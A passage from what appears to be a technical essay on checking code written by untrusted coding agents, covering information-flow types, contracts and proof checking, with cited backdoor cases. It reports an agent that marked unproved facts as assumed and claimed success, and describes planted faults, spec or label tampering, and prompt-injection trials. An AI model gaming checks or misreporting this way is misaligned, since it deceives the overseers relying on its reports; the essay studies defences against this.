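Neither assignment mentions `secret`, and both copy a harmless constant. Yet `leak` always ends up equal to `secret`. To catch this, Volpano and colleagues give commands a type as well. A command has type τ cmd if every variable it assigns is at level τ or higher. The rule for `if` is

```
e : τ      c : τ cmd      c′ : τ cmd
------------------------------------
   if e then c else c′ : τ cmd
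```

so the condition and both branches have to agree on τ. The checker may raise the condition's level. It may lower a command's level, because a command that assigns only H variables also meets the weaker requirement for L. The rule gives four cases:

| Condition reads | Branches assign | Level they can agree on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| public data | a public variable | L | accepted |
| public data | a secret variable | L or H | accepted |
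| a secret | a secret variable | H | accepted |
| a secret | a public variable | none | rejected |

The leaking program falls in the last row. Its condition is H and can't be lowered to L, and its branches are L and can't be raised to H.

The soundness proof follows the same division. Two runs start with the same value in every public variable. If a condition reads only public data, both runs take the same branch. If it reads a secret, they may take different branches, but the rule guarantees that neither branch assigns a public variable. Either way, the public variables still match afterward. Repeating this argument for each kind of command extends the result to the whole program.

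Like any sound checker, this one rejects some harmless code. It rejects `leak := secret - secret`, which always stores 0, because it tracks which variables an expression reads, not their values.

The rules also catch indirect copying. If code copies a key bit by bit through twenty variables and a dozen branches, each variable must be labelled H for its assignment to pass, and the final write to a public output still fails. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a program that uses a secret to choose which array cell to mark, then recovers the secret by searching for the mark. A checker prevents this leak by treating the whole array as secret. These checks depend on the labels, however. An agent that is allowed to choose them can declare the key public and pass every check, so someone else must approve the labels, as with Astrée's assumptions about inputs.

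### A PIN check has to leak something

Taken literally, noninterference would forbid much useful software. Suppose a cash machine stores the PIN 4071, a customer types 1234, and the machine displays "wrong". If the stored PIN had been 1234, it would have displayed "right". The two runs differ only in the secret PIN but produce different public outputs, so the program violates noninterference, as does every working PIN check. In *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, Sabelfeld and Myers give password checks, information purchases and spreadsheet calculations as examples of programs that people consider secure even though they release some secret information.

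The leak from one wrong guess is tiny. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) define a leak as the initial uncertainty minus the remaining uncertainty. If all 10,000 four-digit PINs are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A wrong guess rules out one PIN and leaves 9,999, so it gives away

log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 9,999 ≈ 0.00014 bits

A correct guess reveals all 13.3 bits, but only one guess in 10,000 is correct. Averaged over correct and incorrect guesses, each guess reveals about 0.0015 bits.

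An average leak in bits can be misleading when the code's author may be hostile. Reid, in *On the foundations of quantitative information flow*, summarizes Geoffrey Smith's argument that such an average doesn't limit the threat, and that the chance of guessing the secret in one try is a better measure. For example, a program might publish a 128-bit key in full if the key is a multiple of 1,024, and otherwise reveal only that it isn't. The program leaks about 0.13 bits on average, but one owner in 1,024 loses the whole key. A limit on the average leak would allow this program, but the typing rules reject it.

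Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information, and a language that supports it needs an exception to its rules, which weakens what the analysis can guarantee. Volpano and colleagues found that their soundness theorem no longer holds if the language has an operator for relabeling untrusted data as trusted, and that it is hard to characterize what the analysis still guarantees. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands (2007) describe the main worry as an attacker who abuses the release mechanism to extract more than its designers intended. They sort policies by what a program releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. For the cash machine, a policy might allow only the answer "right" or "wrong", only from the bank's own PIN routine, and only three times before the card locks, because a thief with unlimited tries is certain to find the PIN.

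Sabelfeld and Myers's delimited release precisely defines "what" a program may release. For the PIN check, where *s* is the stored PIN and *p* is the guess, it requires two runs to produce the same public outputs only when "does *s* equal *p*?" has the same answer in both. An ordinary PIN check meets this requirement, but one that also reveals whether the first digit was right does not, because two stored PINs can both differ from the guess while only one shares its first digit.

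Someone still has to decide which releases to allow, and no analyzer can make that decision. A good release policy also doesn't guarantee that the routine is correct. Suppose the programmer adds a master PIN, like the fixed password in the earlier login routine. The machine accepts it whatever the stored PIN is. Delimited release still holds, because a thief who types the master PIN gets in but learns nothing about the stored PIN.

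### Time, termination and chance

The theorem of Volpano and colleagues compares the final values of variables in two runs, and only if both runs finish. A program that loops forever when a secret bit is 1 and stops when it is 0 can pass their rules, although anyone who waits long enough learns the bit. If the program prints as it runs, an observer may learn more from how far it got. Stricter type systems prevent these leaks by rejecting any loop whose condition depends on a secret, and any loop inside a branch whose condition depends on one. This also rules out some ordinary code, such as a loop that runs once for each character of a password.

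Running time is harder to control. The time a cryptographic operation takes may reveal something about its key, according to the abstract of a US research grant listed on Grantome. Published approaches either pad branches so they take equally long, or forbid secrets from determining which branch runs or which memory address the program uses. Cryptographic libraries often follow the second approach, known as constant-time programming, and researchers have built tools that check it. It still relies on the compiler and processor not to reintroduce timing differences.

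Volpano and colleagues point out that their theorem fails for a program that stores a random number in a public variable. The program reveals no secrets, but two runs from identical memories can end differently. Definitions of security for such programs instead compare the sets or probabilities of possible outputs. Definitions for programs with several threads need similar changes, since the order in which threads run can depend on a secret.

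### Use in practice

Memory-safe languages are much more widely used than information-flow types. The best-known information-flow system is Jif, which adds labels to Java. Researchers have used it for substantial case studies, including an email program, but it requires its own compiler. Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026) say in *Filament* that nonstandard compilers have limited the adoption of Jif and similar systems, because companies would have to rewrite existing software and keep a special compiler up to date. SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada, is more established in industry, including aviation and defense. Programmers can declare which inputs each output of a procedure may depend on, and SPARK's tools check those declarations. Many projects, however, use SPARK mainly to prove the absence of run-time errors.

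Recent systems try to avoid a special compiler. *Cocoon* (2023) introduced a library for ordinary Rust that confines secrets to marked blocks, and a program that moves a secret out of its block against the labels doesn't compile. Filament, also a Rust library, attaches labels to individual variables. Ching and colleagues tested it on five programs:

| Program | Lines of code | Lines with labels | Releases |
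|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar matching | 36 | 14 | 1 |
| Battleship game | 293 | 16 | 2 |
| JPMail (email) | 2,006 | 199 | 12 |
| Spotify client | 10,966 | 36 | 7 |
| Servo (browser engine) | 327,160 | 61 | 1 |

A reviewer looking for leaks of the labeled data in these programs could concentrate on the labels and the 23 places where the code releases that data, out of about 340,000 lines. This greatly reduces the work, but including Servo exaggerates the reduction because its policy covers only whether a web page's scripts may read responses from other sites. JPMail, where about one line in ten has a label, is probably a better guide to software that handles secrets throughout. Compile times barely changed for the two largest programs.

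The design of the tool also affects how much a reviewer has to trust. For the Spotify client, Cocoon needed 17 releases where Filament needed 7, and Ching and colleagues judged the extra 10 unnecessary. Every unnecessary release is a place where a hostile author could let out more information than the policy is meant to allow. Both libraries also include an operation that skips the checks, which a team would want to forbid in an agent's code. Ching and colleagues have not proved noninterference for Filament itself, and Filament doesn't cover timing leaks or multithreaded programs.

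### Flow control for agents

Coding agents often need secrets to do their jobs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a key to upload a finished program to a server. Access control can only grant or refuse the agent the key, but the team using the agent wants the key to go to that server and nowhere else, which is a rule about information flow.

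Enforcing such a rule inside the language model itself is an unsolved problem. Any word in the model's input may slightly affect any word in its output, so *GIF* (2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a target for the model and proposes measuring the amount of flow instead. But the code the model writes is an ordinary program that a type checker can handle.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses types to control information flow. The agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly, and TACIT runs only those that compile. To use a file or the network, a program needs a capability, a value that grants access. An experimental compiler feature records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. TACIT wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`, and the agent can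 process this data only with functions that use no capabilities. The compiler therefore accepts a function that counts the words in a secret report but rejects one that also writes the report to an ordinary file, because writing uses the file's capability. Results stay wrapped, and the agent lacks permission to unwrap them. If it prints one, the user sees the content and the agent sees asterisks.

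Odersky and colleagues assume that the model may be a fully cooperating attacker. They tested two models on a project with a folder of secrets, using 120 combinations of ordinary tasks with planted malicious instructions, plus 11 direct requests for the secrets. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output:

| Model | Trials | With `Classified` | Without it |
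|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instructions (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct requests (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted instructions (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Direct requests (11) | 100% | 27.3% |

The protection did little to reduce task performance. With `Classified`, Claude completed 99.2% of its tasks and MiniMax 90.0%. On a benchmark of real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. On simulated customer service, all three models tested did slightly better with TACIT.

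TACIT's perfect scores are encouraging, but its type system is a stronger reason to trust it, because 131 trials can't cover every program an agent might write. The attacks tried to persuade the models to leak information. A more capable agent that searched for bugs in the experimental type checker would be a harder test, and Rust's history suggests that such bugs exist. TACIT also doesn't cover timing, termination or logic errors. If the agent may run external commands, the guarantee for those commands depends on which ones the team allows.

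In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer leaves a hole in a Scala program for a model to fill, and the model's code can use only the capabilities in scope at that point. The same compiler checks the generated code and the program around it, even if the model deliberately writes harmful code. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) instead tracks labels while the program runs, because an agent may generate code on the fly that no earlier analysis could have covered. The paper includes a proof of noninterference.

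These systems mainly control what an agent's code does while the agent is working, rather than checking the software it delivers. If an agent uses TACIT to edit a Python project, the compiler checks the Scala program that makes the edit but treats the new Python code as text to save in a file. That code could contain a leak that starts only after the customer installs it. To extend the guarantee to delivered code, a team would have to write the software in a language with flow types, set the labels and permitted releases itself, and reject any patch from the agent that changes them.

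## Proving code against a written specification

Information-flow types can keep a PIN secret, but they can't establish that a withdrawal takes the right amount out of an account. That requires a specification of what a withdrawal should do. Deductive verification starts from such a specification and proves that the code meets it on every input, so it can catch logic faults that memory-safety and information-flow rules don't cover. Until recently it was far too expensive for most software, but coding agents can now write the proofs as well as the code.

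### A contract for a withdrawal

Programmers usually write the specification as contracts, one for each procedure. A precondition states what must be true when the procedure starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks them with `requires` and `ensures`:

```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (rest: int)
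  requires 0 < amount <= balance
  ensures  rest == balance - amount
{
  rest := balance - amount;
}
```

The caller must ensure that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance. In return, the procedure guarantees that `rest` equals the balance minus the amount. The verifier checks the body once, assuming the precondition, and requires a proof at every call that the precondition holds. A caller relies only on the contract, so the verifier can work through a large program one procedure at a time, as a type checker does.

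Now suppose the agent that wrote the procedure planted a fault in the body:

```
  rest := balance - amount;
  if amount == 1000 { rest := rest - 1; }
```

A customer who withdraws exactly 1,000 loses an extra unit. The program doesn't crash, misuse memory or leak anything, so neither Astrée's standard checks nor Rust's compiler would flag the same logic written in a language they support.

Random testing is unlikely to help either. A test that picks an amount between 1 and 1,000,000 has one chance in a million of picking 1,000. A hundred such tests find the fault with probability

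1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 0.01%, and it would take about 693,000 tests to reach even odds. The verifier rejects the code on the first attempt, and would do so whichever amount the author had chosen.

### From code to a formula

The verifier can work backward from the postcondition, using a calculation that Dijkstra developed in the 1970s. For an assignment, it replaces the variable with the expression that the program assigns to it. If `rest == balance - amount` has to hold after `rest := rest - 1`, then `rest - 1 == balance - amount` has to hold before it. An `if` gives one condition for each branch. In the faulty procedure, this must therefore be true just before the `if`, where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and":

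(amount = 1000 ⇒ rest − 1 = balance − amount) ∧ (amount ≠ 1000 ⇒ rest = balance − amount)

One more step back, through the first assignment, replaces `rest` with `balance - amount`:

(amount = 1000 ⇒ balance − amount − 1 = balance − amount) ∧ (amount ≠ 1000 ⇒ balance − amount = balance − amount)

The second half is always true. The equation in the first half reduces to −1 = 0, so that half is true only if the amount isn't 1,000. The precondition has to guarantee the whole formula, but it allows 1,000, so the proof fails. The claim that the precondition implies the computed formula is called a proof obligation.

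To check the obligation, the verifier has a solver search for numbers that satisfy the precondition but make the formula false. Such numbers exist for the faulty procedure, which returns −1 instead of 0 when the balance and amount are both 1,000. Without the fault, the formula reduces to balance − amount = balance − amount, which no numbers can make false, so the procedure is correct for every balance and amount the precondition allows.

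What verification catches depends on the contract. With the weaker postcondition `rest < balance`, the faulty body would verify. It would also verify if an agent that may edit contracts added `amount != 1000` to the precondition. Every call would then need a proof that the amount is not 1,000, so verification would fail in the code where a customer enters the amount. Contracts also restrict side effects. A Dafny procedure has to declare which existing objects it may change, so a withdrawal that secretly altered someone else's account would fail verification unless its contract allowed the change.

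### Loops need an invariant

The backward calculation needs help with a loop, because the verifier doesn't know how many times the loop will run. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the loop test. This procedure takes a fee of 5 units a month for *n* months:

```
method PayFees(start: int, n: int) returns (rest: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures  rest == start - 5 * n
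{
  rest := start;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant rest == start - 5 * k
  {
    rest := rest - 5;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The verifier turns the invariant into three obligations:

- The invariant holds at the start. Here *k* is 0 and `rest` equals `start`.
- Each round preserves it. If `rest` is start − 5*k* before a round, then it is start − 5*k* − 5 afterward, which is start − 5(*k* + 1).
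- When the loop ends, it implies the postcondition. At that point *k* is at least *n*, and the invariant limits it to at most *n*, so *k* equals *n* and `rest` is start − 5*n*.

If the loop body took an extra unit only in month 37, the second obligation would fail. Dafny separately proves that the loop ends, by finding a quantity that shrinks in every round and can't shrink forever, in this case *n* − *k*.

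An abstract interpreter finds invariants automatically, but only of the kinds its domains can describe. Neither intervals nor octagons can express `rest == start - 5 * k`. In deductive verification, a person or an agent can write whatever invariant the proof needs, and nobody has to trust it. A false invariant fails one of the first two obligations, and a true one that is too weak fails the second or third. An untrusted agent may therefore write invariants freely, just as it may add hints to Astrée, but someone else has to approve the contract.

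### Solvers and proof kernels

Verus, a verifier for Rust, handles its obligations much as Dafny does. It translates the program and its contracts into queries for a solver called z3 (Philipp, 2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*). Verus accepts a procedure if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no values break the contract.

Solvers of this type first treat each comparison, such as *x* > 0, as simply true or false, and search for a combination of these values that satisfies the query. A second component then checks the arithmetic and rejects impossible combinations. It might add the rule that *x* > 0 and *x* < 0 can't both be true, and the search resumes. The solver stops when it finds a combination that is arithmetically possible, when no combinations remain, or when it runs out of time. A timeout leaves the obligation unproved, so the verifier rejects the code.

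Anyone can check a counterexample by putting the numbers into the program, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves nothing to inspect. A certificate fills that gap. Philipp gives a small example with two statements, *x* and *y*, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true and condition 2 would fail, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 makes *y* true and condition 4 fails, so no combination works. A certificate lists such steps and the conditions each one uses, so a simple checker can follow it without searching. Philipp had agents extend z3 to write certificates and build verified checkers for them, and they certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. The standard version of Verus accepts z3's answers without this check, and z3 has had dozens of recorded bugs that could make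 a false claim pass.

In proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, a person or an agent writes the proof with tools that fill in routine steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. For the withdrawal, the theorem would be that for all whole numbers *b* and *a* with 0 < *a* ≤ *b*, the procedure returns *b* − *a*. A proof for the faulty version would have to cover the case *a* = 1000 and show that *b* − 1001 equals *b* − 1000. No valid series of steps proves this, so a correct kernel will reject every attempted proof.

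| | Dafny, Verus | Rocq, Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What the author writes | code, contracts, invariants and hints | definitions, theorems and detailed proofs |
| What completes the proof | mostly the solver | a person or agent, with some automation |
| What decides | the solver's answer | the kernel's check of each step |
| If the code is wrong | an error, often with a counterexample | no proof ever passes |
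| Main limit | claims too hard for the solver | the work of writing proofs |

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the verification company Galois, describes a trade-off between solvers and proof assistants. Solvers accept only a simple logical language, which makes them so predictable that Amazon's cloud service runs one a billion times a day to check access rules. Proof assistants are general enough for Fermat's Last Theorem but notoriously hard to use.

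Solvers and proof assistants each have an advantage for a team that suspects sabotage. A counterexample from a solver shows the reviewer exactly what goes wrong. When an agent can't finish a proof in a proof assistant, the cause may be a planted fault or just a hard theorem, and someone has to find out which. But the proof assistant's kernel is much smaller than a solver, so the team has less code to trust.

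### What proofs used to cost

seL4, the core of an operating system, is the standard example of how much work it used to take to prove code correct. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs. For most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving there were none.

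CompCert, a C compiler, was another early success. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) credits it with showing that a realistic compiler could be verified with a proof assistant. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny's designers wanted to reduce the effort of writing proofs by leaving more of the work to a solver.

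Agents were already useful for this work in 2025, though they didn't yet save time. A Galois researcher had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, formalize a 2009 paper in Lean. It got about halfway, writing nearly all of the 2,535 lines itself. The researcher thought doing the job by hand would have been much faster, mainly because the agent occasionally got a concept wrong and then built on the error.

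*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on security software that agents had written and verified by mid-2026 in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada. The human supervisor wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for it. The collection has 77,700 lines, including a hash map that people had written. Solvers proved nearly all of its 49,280 proof obligations, and an agent wrote proofs in Isabelle for the rest.

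Three of the components took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. One of them took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks to write a comparable version. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human effort, but this rests on a single comparison. Most of the proofs establish only that no run-time error can occur. A few components, including the AES encryption code, are proved to compute the right result.

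Agents are now proving properties of software that millions of people use. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents' work on a widely used compression library, where the proof for one function alone runs to 183,268 lines. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which cover the protocol's guarantees down to the machine code. One of these guarantees is forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key.

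### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The broadest study so far is *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Anthropic and the startup Theorem published in October 2026. It starts from the observation that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so defenders need proof that code is free of them.

Specifications are usually the hard part of applying this to existing code, but Anthropic and Theorem found an easy source of them in Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. A fuzz test feeds a library generated inputs and checks for crashes. The researchers took existing tests and turned each expected outcome into a theorem about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that the program exits normally,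 without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable fraction of them.

Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover 239 test entry points in 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The total is 900 times as much proof as seL4 needed, and more than anyone could have paid people to write. The comparison somewhat overstates the achievement, since the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the full correctness proved for seL4.

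Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. They were presumably accidental, but they matter for sabotage because they show how many bugs can survive continuous automated testing.

The guarantee covers only code compiled for RISC-V processors and run as a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory. It also relies on a model of how Linux behaves. OpenNET points out that it excludes faults involving threads, libraries loaded at run time or misbehaving hardware. Most users run these libraries on other processors, so the machine code they use differs from the code in the proofs. Each proof also covers only what its test exercises, which excludes any function the test never calls. Besides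 the 239 successes, Anthropic published specifications for targets that it could not prove, and for some libraries Claude had to change the code first.

Ruling out crashes closes an important route for an attacker, because memory errors are the largest class of exploited vulnerabilities in C and C++. It doesn't catch the withdrawal fault, which never causes a crash. Two smaller parts of the study went further and proved that code does what it should. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. In the other, it generated a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows the language as defined by CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs through both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed for 99.95% of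 the programs, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

### Seven planted faults

Anthropic and Theorem reportedly also tested the methods on seven faults planted in the Rust interpreter. The proof caught all seven, while random tests missed five.

The trial seems to confirm on real code what the withdrawal example suggests. The test result is more informative than the proof's perfect score, because it indicates that most of the faults appeared only on rare inputs. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, since any fault that makes the interpreter depart from its specification must break the proof if the verifier and solver are correct. The score mainly shows that the specification was detailed enough to cover those seven behaviors, whereas a loose one would have missed some of them.

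Catching all seven faults is much weaker evidence of how often a proof would stop a saboteur. Even if someone had drawn the seven at random from a larger collection, a perfect score would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true catch rate as low as about 65%. A saboteur also doesn't choose at random. If the testers picked faults that changed the interpreter's results, this proof was bound to catch them. An adversary who has read the specification would look for harm that it permits. For the interpreter, that could mean anything outside the supported subset of Python, or effects such as running time that a proof about results doesn't limit.

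The source of the specification matters just as much. A specification for a Python interpreter can be tested through random comparisons with CPython, so an agent that slipped something odd into it would run some risk of exposure. The no-crash theorems have a similar advantage, since they derive from tests that existed before Claude began its proofs. Most new software has no reference version. If an agent writes both the withdrawal procedure and its contract, it can write the extra unit into the postcondition, and the proof will still succeed. A reader would notice this in a two-line contract but could easily miss it in one with two thousand lines.

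A trial aimed at sabotage would let the attackers read the approved specification and count an attack as successful only if it does agreed harm and still passes the proof. It would also need harmless changes as a control, because proofs often break when someone merely reorganizes the code. A team that rejects every change with a broken proof needs to know how often an agent can repair the proofs that harmless changes break.

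### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

In the Anthropic study, one company's model wrote 180 million lines of proof that nobody will read. By Kleppmann's argument, this can be acceptable because checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one is hard. If a language model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. A team could then skip reviewing an agent's code, just as programmers don't read the machine code their compilers produce.

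Kleppmann was writing about mistakes, but the argument applies equally to a hostile prover, because a proof checker, like a sound analyzer, gives the same result whatever the author's motives. The argument holds only if the agent can't bypass the checker, and agents have tried to. Proof languages include commands that accept a fact without proof, which are convenient while work is in progress. In the SPARK project, an agent that couldn't prove some obligations marked the facts as assumed and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp prohibited this, but in later work the agent excluded code from verification altogether in many places. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions outright because some code, such as network access, needs them.

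The commands that accept a fact without proof are keywords, so a tool can list every use of them, as with Rust's `unsafe` blocks. In the project with z3 certificates, a tool compares this list with an approved one and fails if the two differ.

Kleppmann's description of the checker also fits a kernel such as Rocq's better than it fits Verus or Dafny, which normally rely on a large solver. Even with a perfect checker, the theorem has to be the right one. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification but considers this progress, because a specification is vastly easier to write than a proof. AI could also help by translating between formal and ordinary language, a risk Kleppmann calls manageable. That seems reasonable if the agent only makes mistakes, but much less so if it may be a saboteur, because the translator controls what the reviewer believes the proof means.

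Some projects therefore prevent agents from changing the specification on their own. The agents that worked on the compression library could propose changes to the specification, but a person had to approve each one. In Philipp's later project, a human and separate reviewing agents examine a specification before the project freezes it, and the system then refuses edits from the agents that write the code. When Philipp tested these defenses with attacks, the verified checkers stopped all of them, but the tools that enforce the process had six gaps, which the project then fixed.

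Reviewing a specification can itself be a large job. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that someone has to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still more dense logic than most reviewers could read with care. In the Galois experiment, more than 60% of the Lean code was definitions, and the researcher could not be certain of the result without carefully auditing all of it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They wrote this for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, who is very optimistic about the technology, also takes little comfort in the label "formally verified" because people use it to mean so many different things.

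In Philipp's SPARK collection, an agent wrote code for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers, and swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof obligation still passed, because no contract stated the formula. The opening exchange with another program also succeeded. The project found the error when the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

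## Faults that the checked property does not cover

The SSH code with the swapped fields passed every check because nobody had stated the rule it broke. Sabotage that breaks a rule the team never wrote down can get past a sound tool in the same way, even if the tool has no bugs.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) uses the term "arbitrary properties" for rules that belong to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Toolmakers can't build these in as they can memory safety, so somebody has to state them before a tool can check them. Drescher (2026) writes in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* that attention is shifting to logic bugs as memory-safe languages like Rust spread. Saboteurs have the same reason to shift, because if a team accepts only code that a sound tool has cleared of memory errors, a planted fault has to be of some other kind.

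| Fault | Property that would cover it | Checks that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | The output has a stated relation to the input | Proof against a specification; comparison with a second implementation |
| Missing permission check | No protected action happens unless the check has succeeded | Proof of that rule; tests with requests that should fail |
| Weak cryptography | Outsiders can't predict or read what should be secret | Review by cryptographers; a security proof that states its assumptions |
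| Excessive use of resources | Time and memory stay under a stated limit | Worst-case timing analysis; tests with larger and larger inputs |

### Wrong results

A library can be memory-safe and still give wrong answers. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) examines a fault in an older version of `regex`, a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or just b". In the text `zabb`, the library should have returned the whole of `zabb`, because that match starts earliest, but it returned only `b`. Rust's type system has no rule about which match comes first, so the code compiled.

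To find such a fault, testers compare the program's output with a known right answer, called an oracle. matklad recommends writing a slow, simple version of an algorithm alongside the fast one and running both on random inputs. A small test program built for this purpose first found a different bug in the same version of `regex`, and then the one matklad was looking for. matklad concedes that this is weak evidence, since a bug is easier to find when you already know what it is.

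Comparing the two versions on random inputs can still miss a rare planted fault, as in the withdrawal example, but proving that they always agree would not. With either method, someone other than the agent that wrote the fast version should write the simple one, because the same agent could put the same fault in both.

Even without a second version to compare against, a tester can check some properties that the right answer must have. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads a function's name and documentation, infers a property the function should have, and tests it on many generated inputs. The agent found that a function in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from a distribution that contains only positive ones. A calculation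 was losing nearly all its precision for some inputs. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, but the researchers wrote another, which NumPy's maintainers accepted.

"Every result is positive" is a very loose property, since a function that always returned 1 would satisfy it. Loose properties still catch many honest mistakes, because a programmer who makes a mistake isn't trying to keep the property true. But a saboteur who knows the property can keep it true and change something else.

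### Missing permission checks

In February 2014, Apple fixed a fault in how iPhones, iPads and Macs connected to secure websites. When a device connects, the server sends a certificate and signs part of the exchange to show that it holds the matching key. One duplicated line made Apple's code jump to the end of the routine before checking that signature, and the routine then returned a success code. Anyone who controlled the network, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi hotspot, could impersonate a secure site. The fault had been in iPhone software since 2012. It looked like an editing slip, and nobody has shown that it was anything else.

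The duplicated line caused no crash or memory error, so a proof that the routine was free of run-time errors would have succeeded. The line violated a different property, that the routine reports success only if the signature is valid. This property can be written as a one-line postcondition, and a verifier would have rejected the code because one path reports success without establishing that the signature is valid. A test that connected to a server with an invalid signature would also have caught the fault, with less effort. So would a compiler warning that the signature check was unreachable, but the usual warning settings did not include it. The postcondition is the strongest of these checks because it covers every way of wrongly reporting success, whereas the warning covers only unreachable code.

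Sometimes the code never had the check it needed. In 2019 the US title insurer First American Financial repaired a website that let anyone with a link to one document open other customers' documents by changing a number in the link. About 885 million files were exposed. A scanner that looks for suspicious code may find nothing here, because the fault is a missing check. The property to verify is that the site sends a document only to someone entitled to see it. A tester can check this by logging in as one customer and requesting another's files. Information-flow labels would also cover it if each document's label named its owner, since sending the document to anyone else would then violate its label.

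In November 2003, someone sabotaged a public copy of the Linux kernel's source code by adding two lines that would have given administrator rights to any program that made one unusual request. Developers noticed because the change had no counterpart in the main repository's records, and it never reached a release. A contract that limits side effects would have ruled out the change, because the altered procedure waits for another program to finish and has no reason to change the caller's rights. Such contracts are especially useful against sabotage because they forbid any side effect the team didn't list, so the team doesn't have to imagine each attack.

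### Weak cryptography

Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in a 2006 standard, is the best-known case in which the specification itself was suspect. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard printed without explaining how anyone had chosen them. If *s* is the generator's secret state, its output comes from *sQ* and its next state from *sP*. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out what follows if somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*:

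*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*)

Anyone who knows *d* can work out the generator's next state from about 32 bytes of output, and so predict everything it produces afterward. Calculating *d* from *P* and *Q* is infeasible, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first. In September 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised against using the generator that month, and in 2014 it announced the generator's removal from the standard.

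A program that followed the standard exactly could have been correctly proved to conform to it. But users needed a generator whose next output nobody could predict, including whoever chose the constants. No analyzer can establish that from the program's text, because it depends on what people know. A mathematical proof of unpredictability would have had to assume that nobody knows *d*, and a reader could then have questioned that assumption. Cryptographers found the problem by studying the algorithm. A common precaution is to derive constants by a public procedure that leaves the designer no choice.

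Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in some of its firewalls, with its own value for the constant *Q*. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorized code in the firewalls' software. Outside researchers then worked out that someone had replaced *Q* in 2012. The code performs the same operations with either value, so it satisfies the same rules on memory, termination and information flow. A comparison with an approved list of constants would have caught the change.

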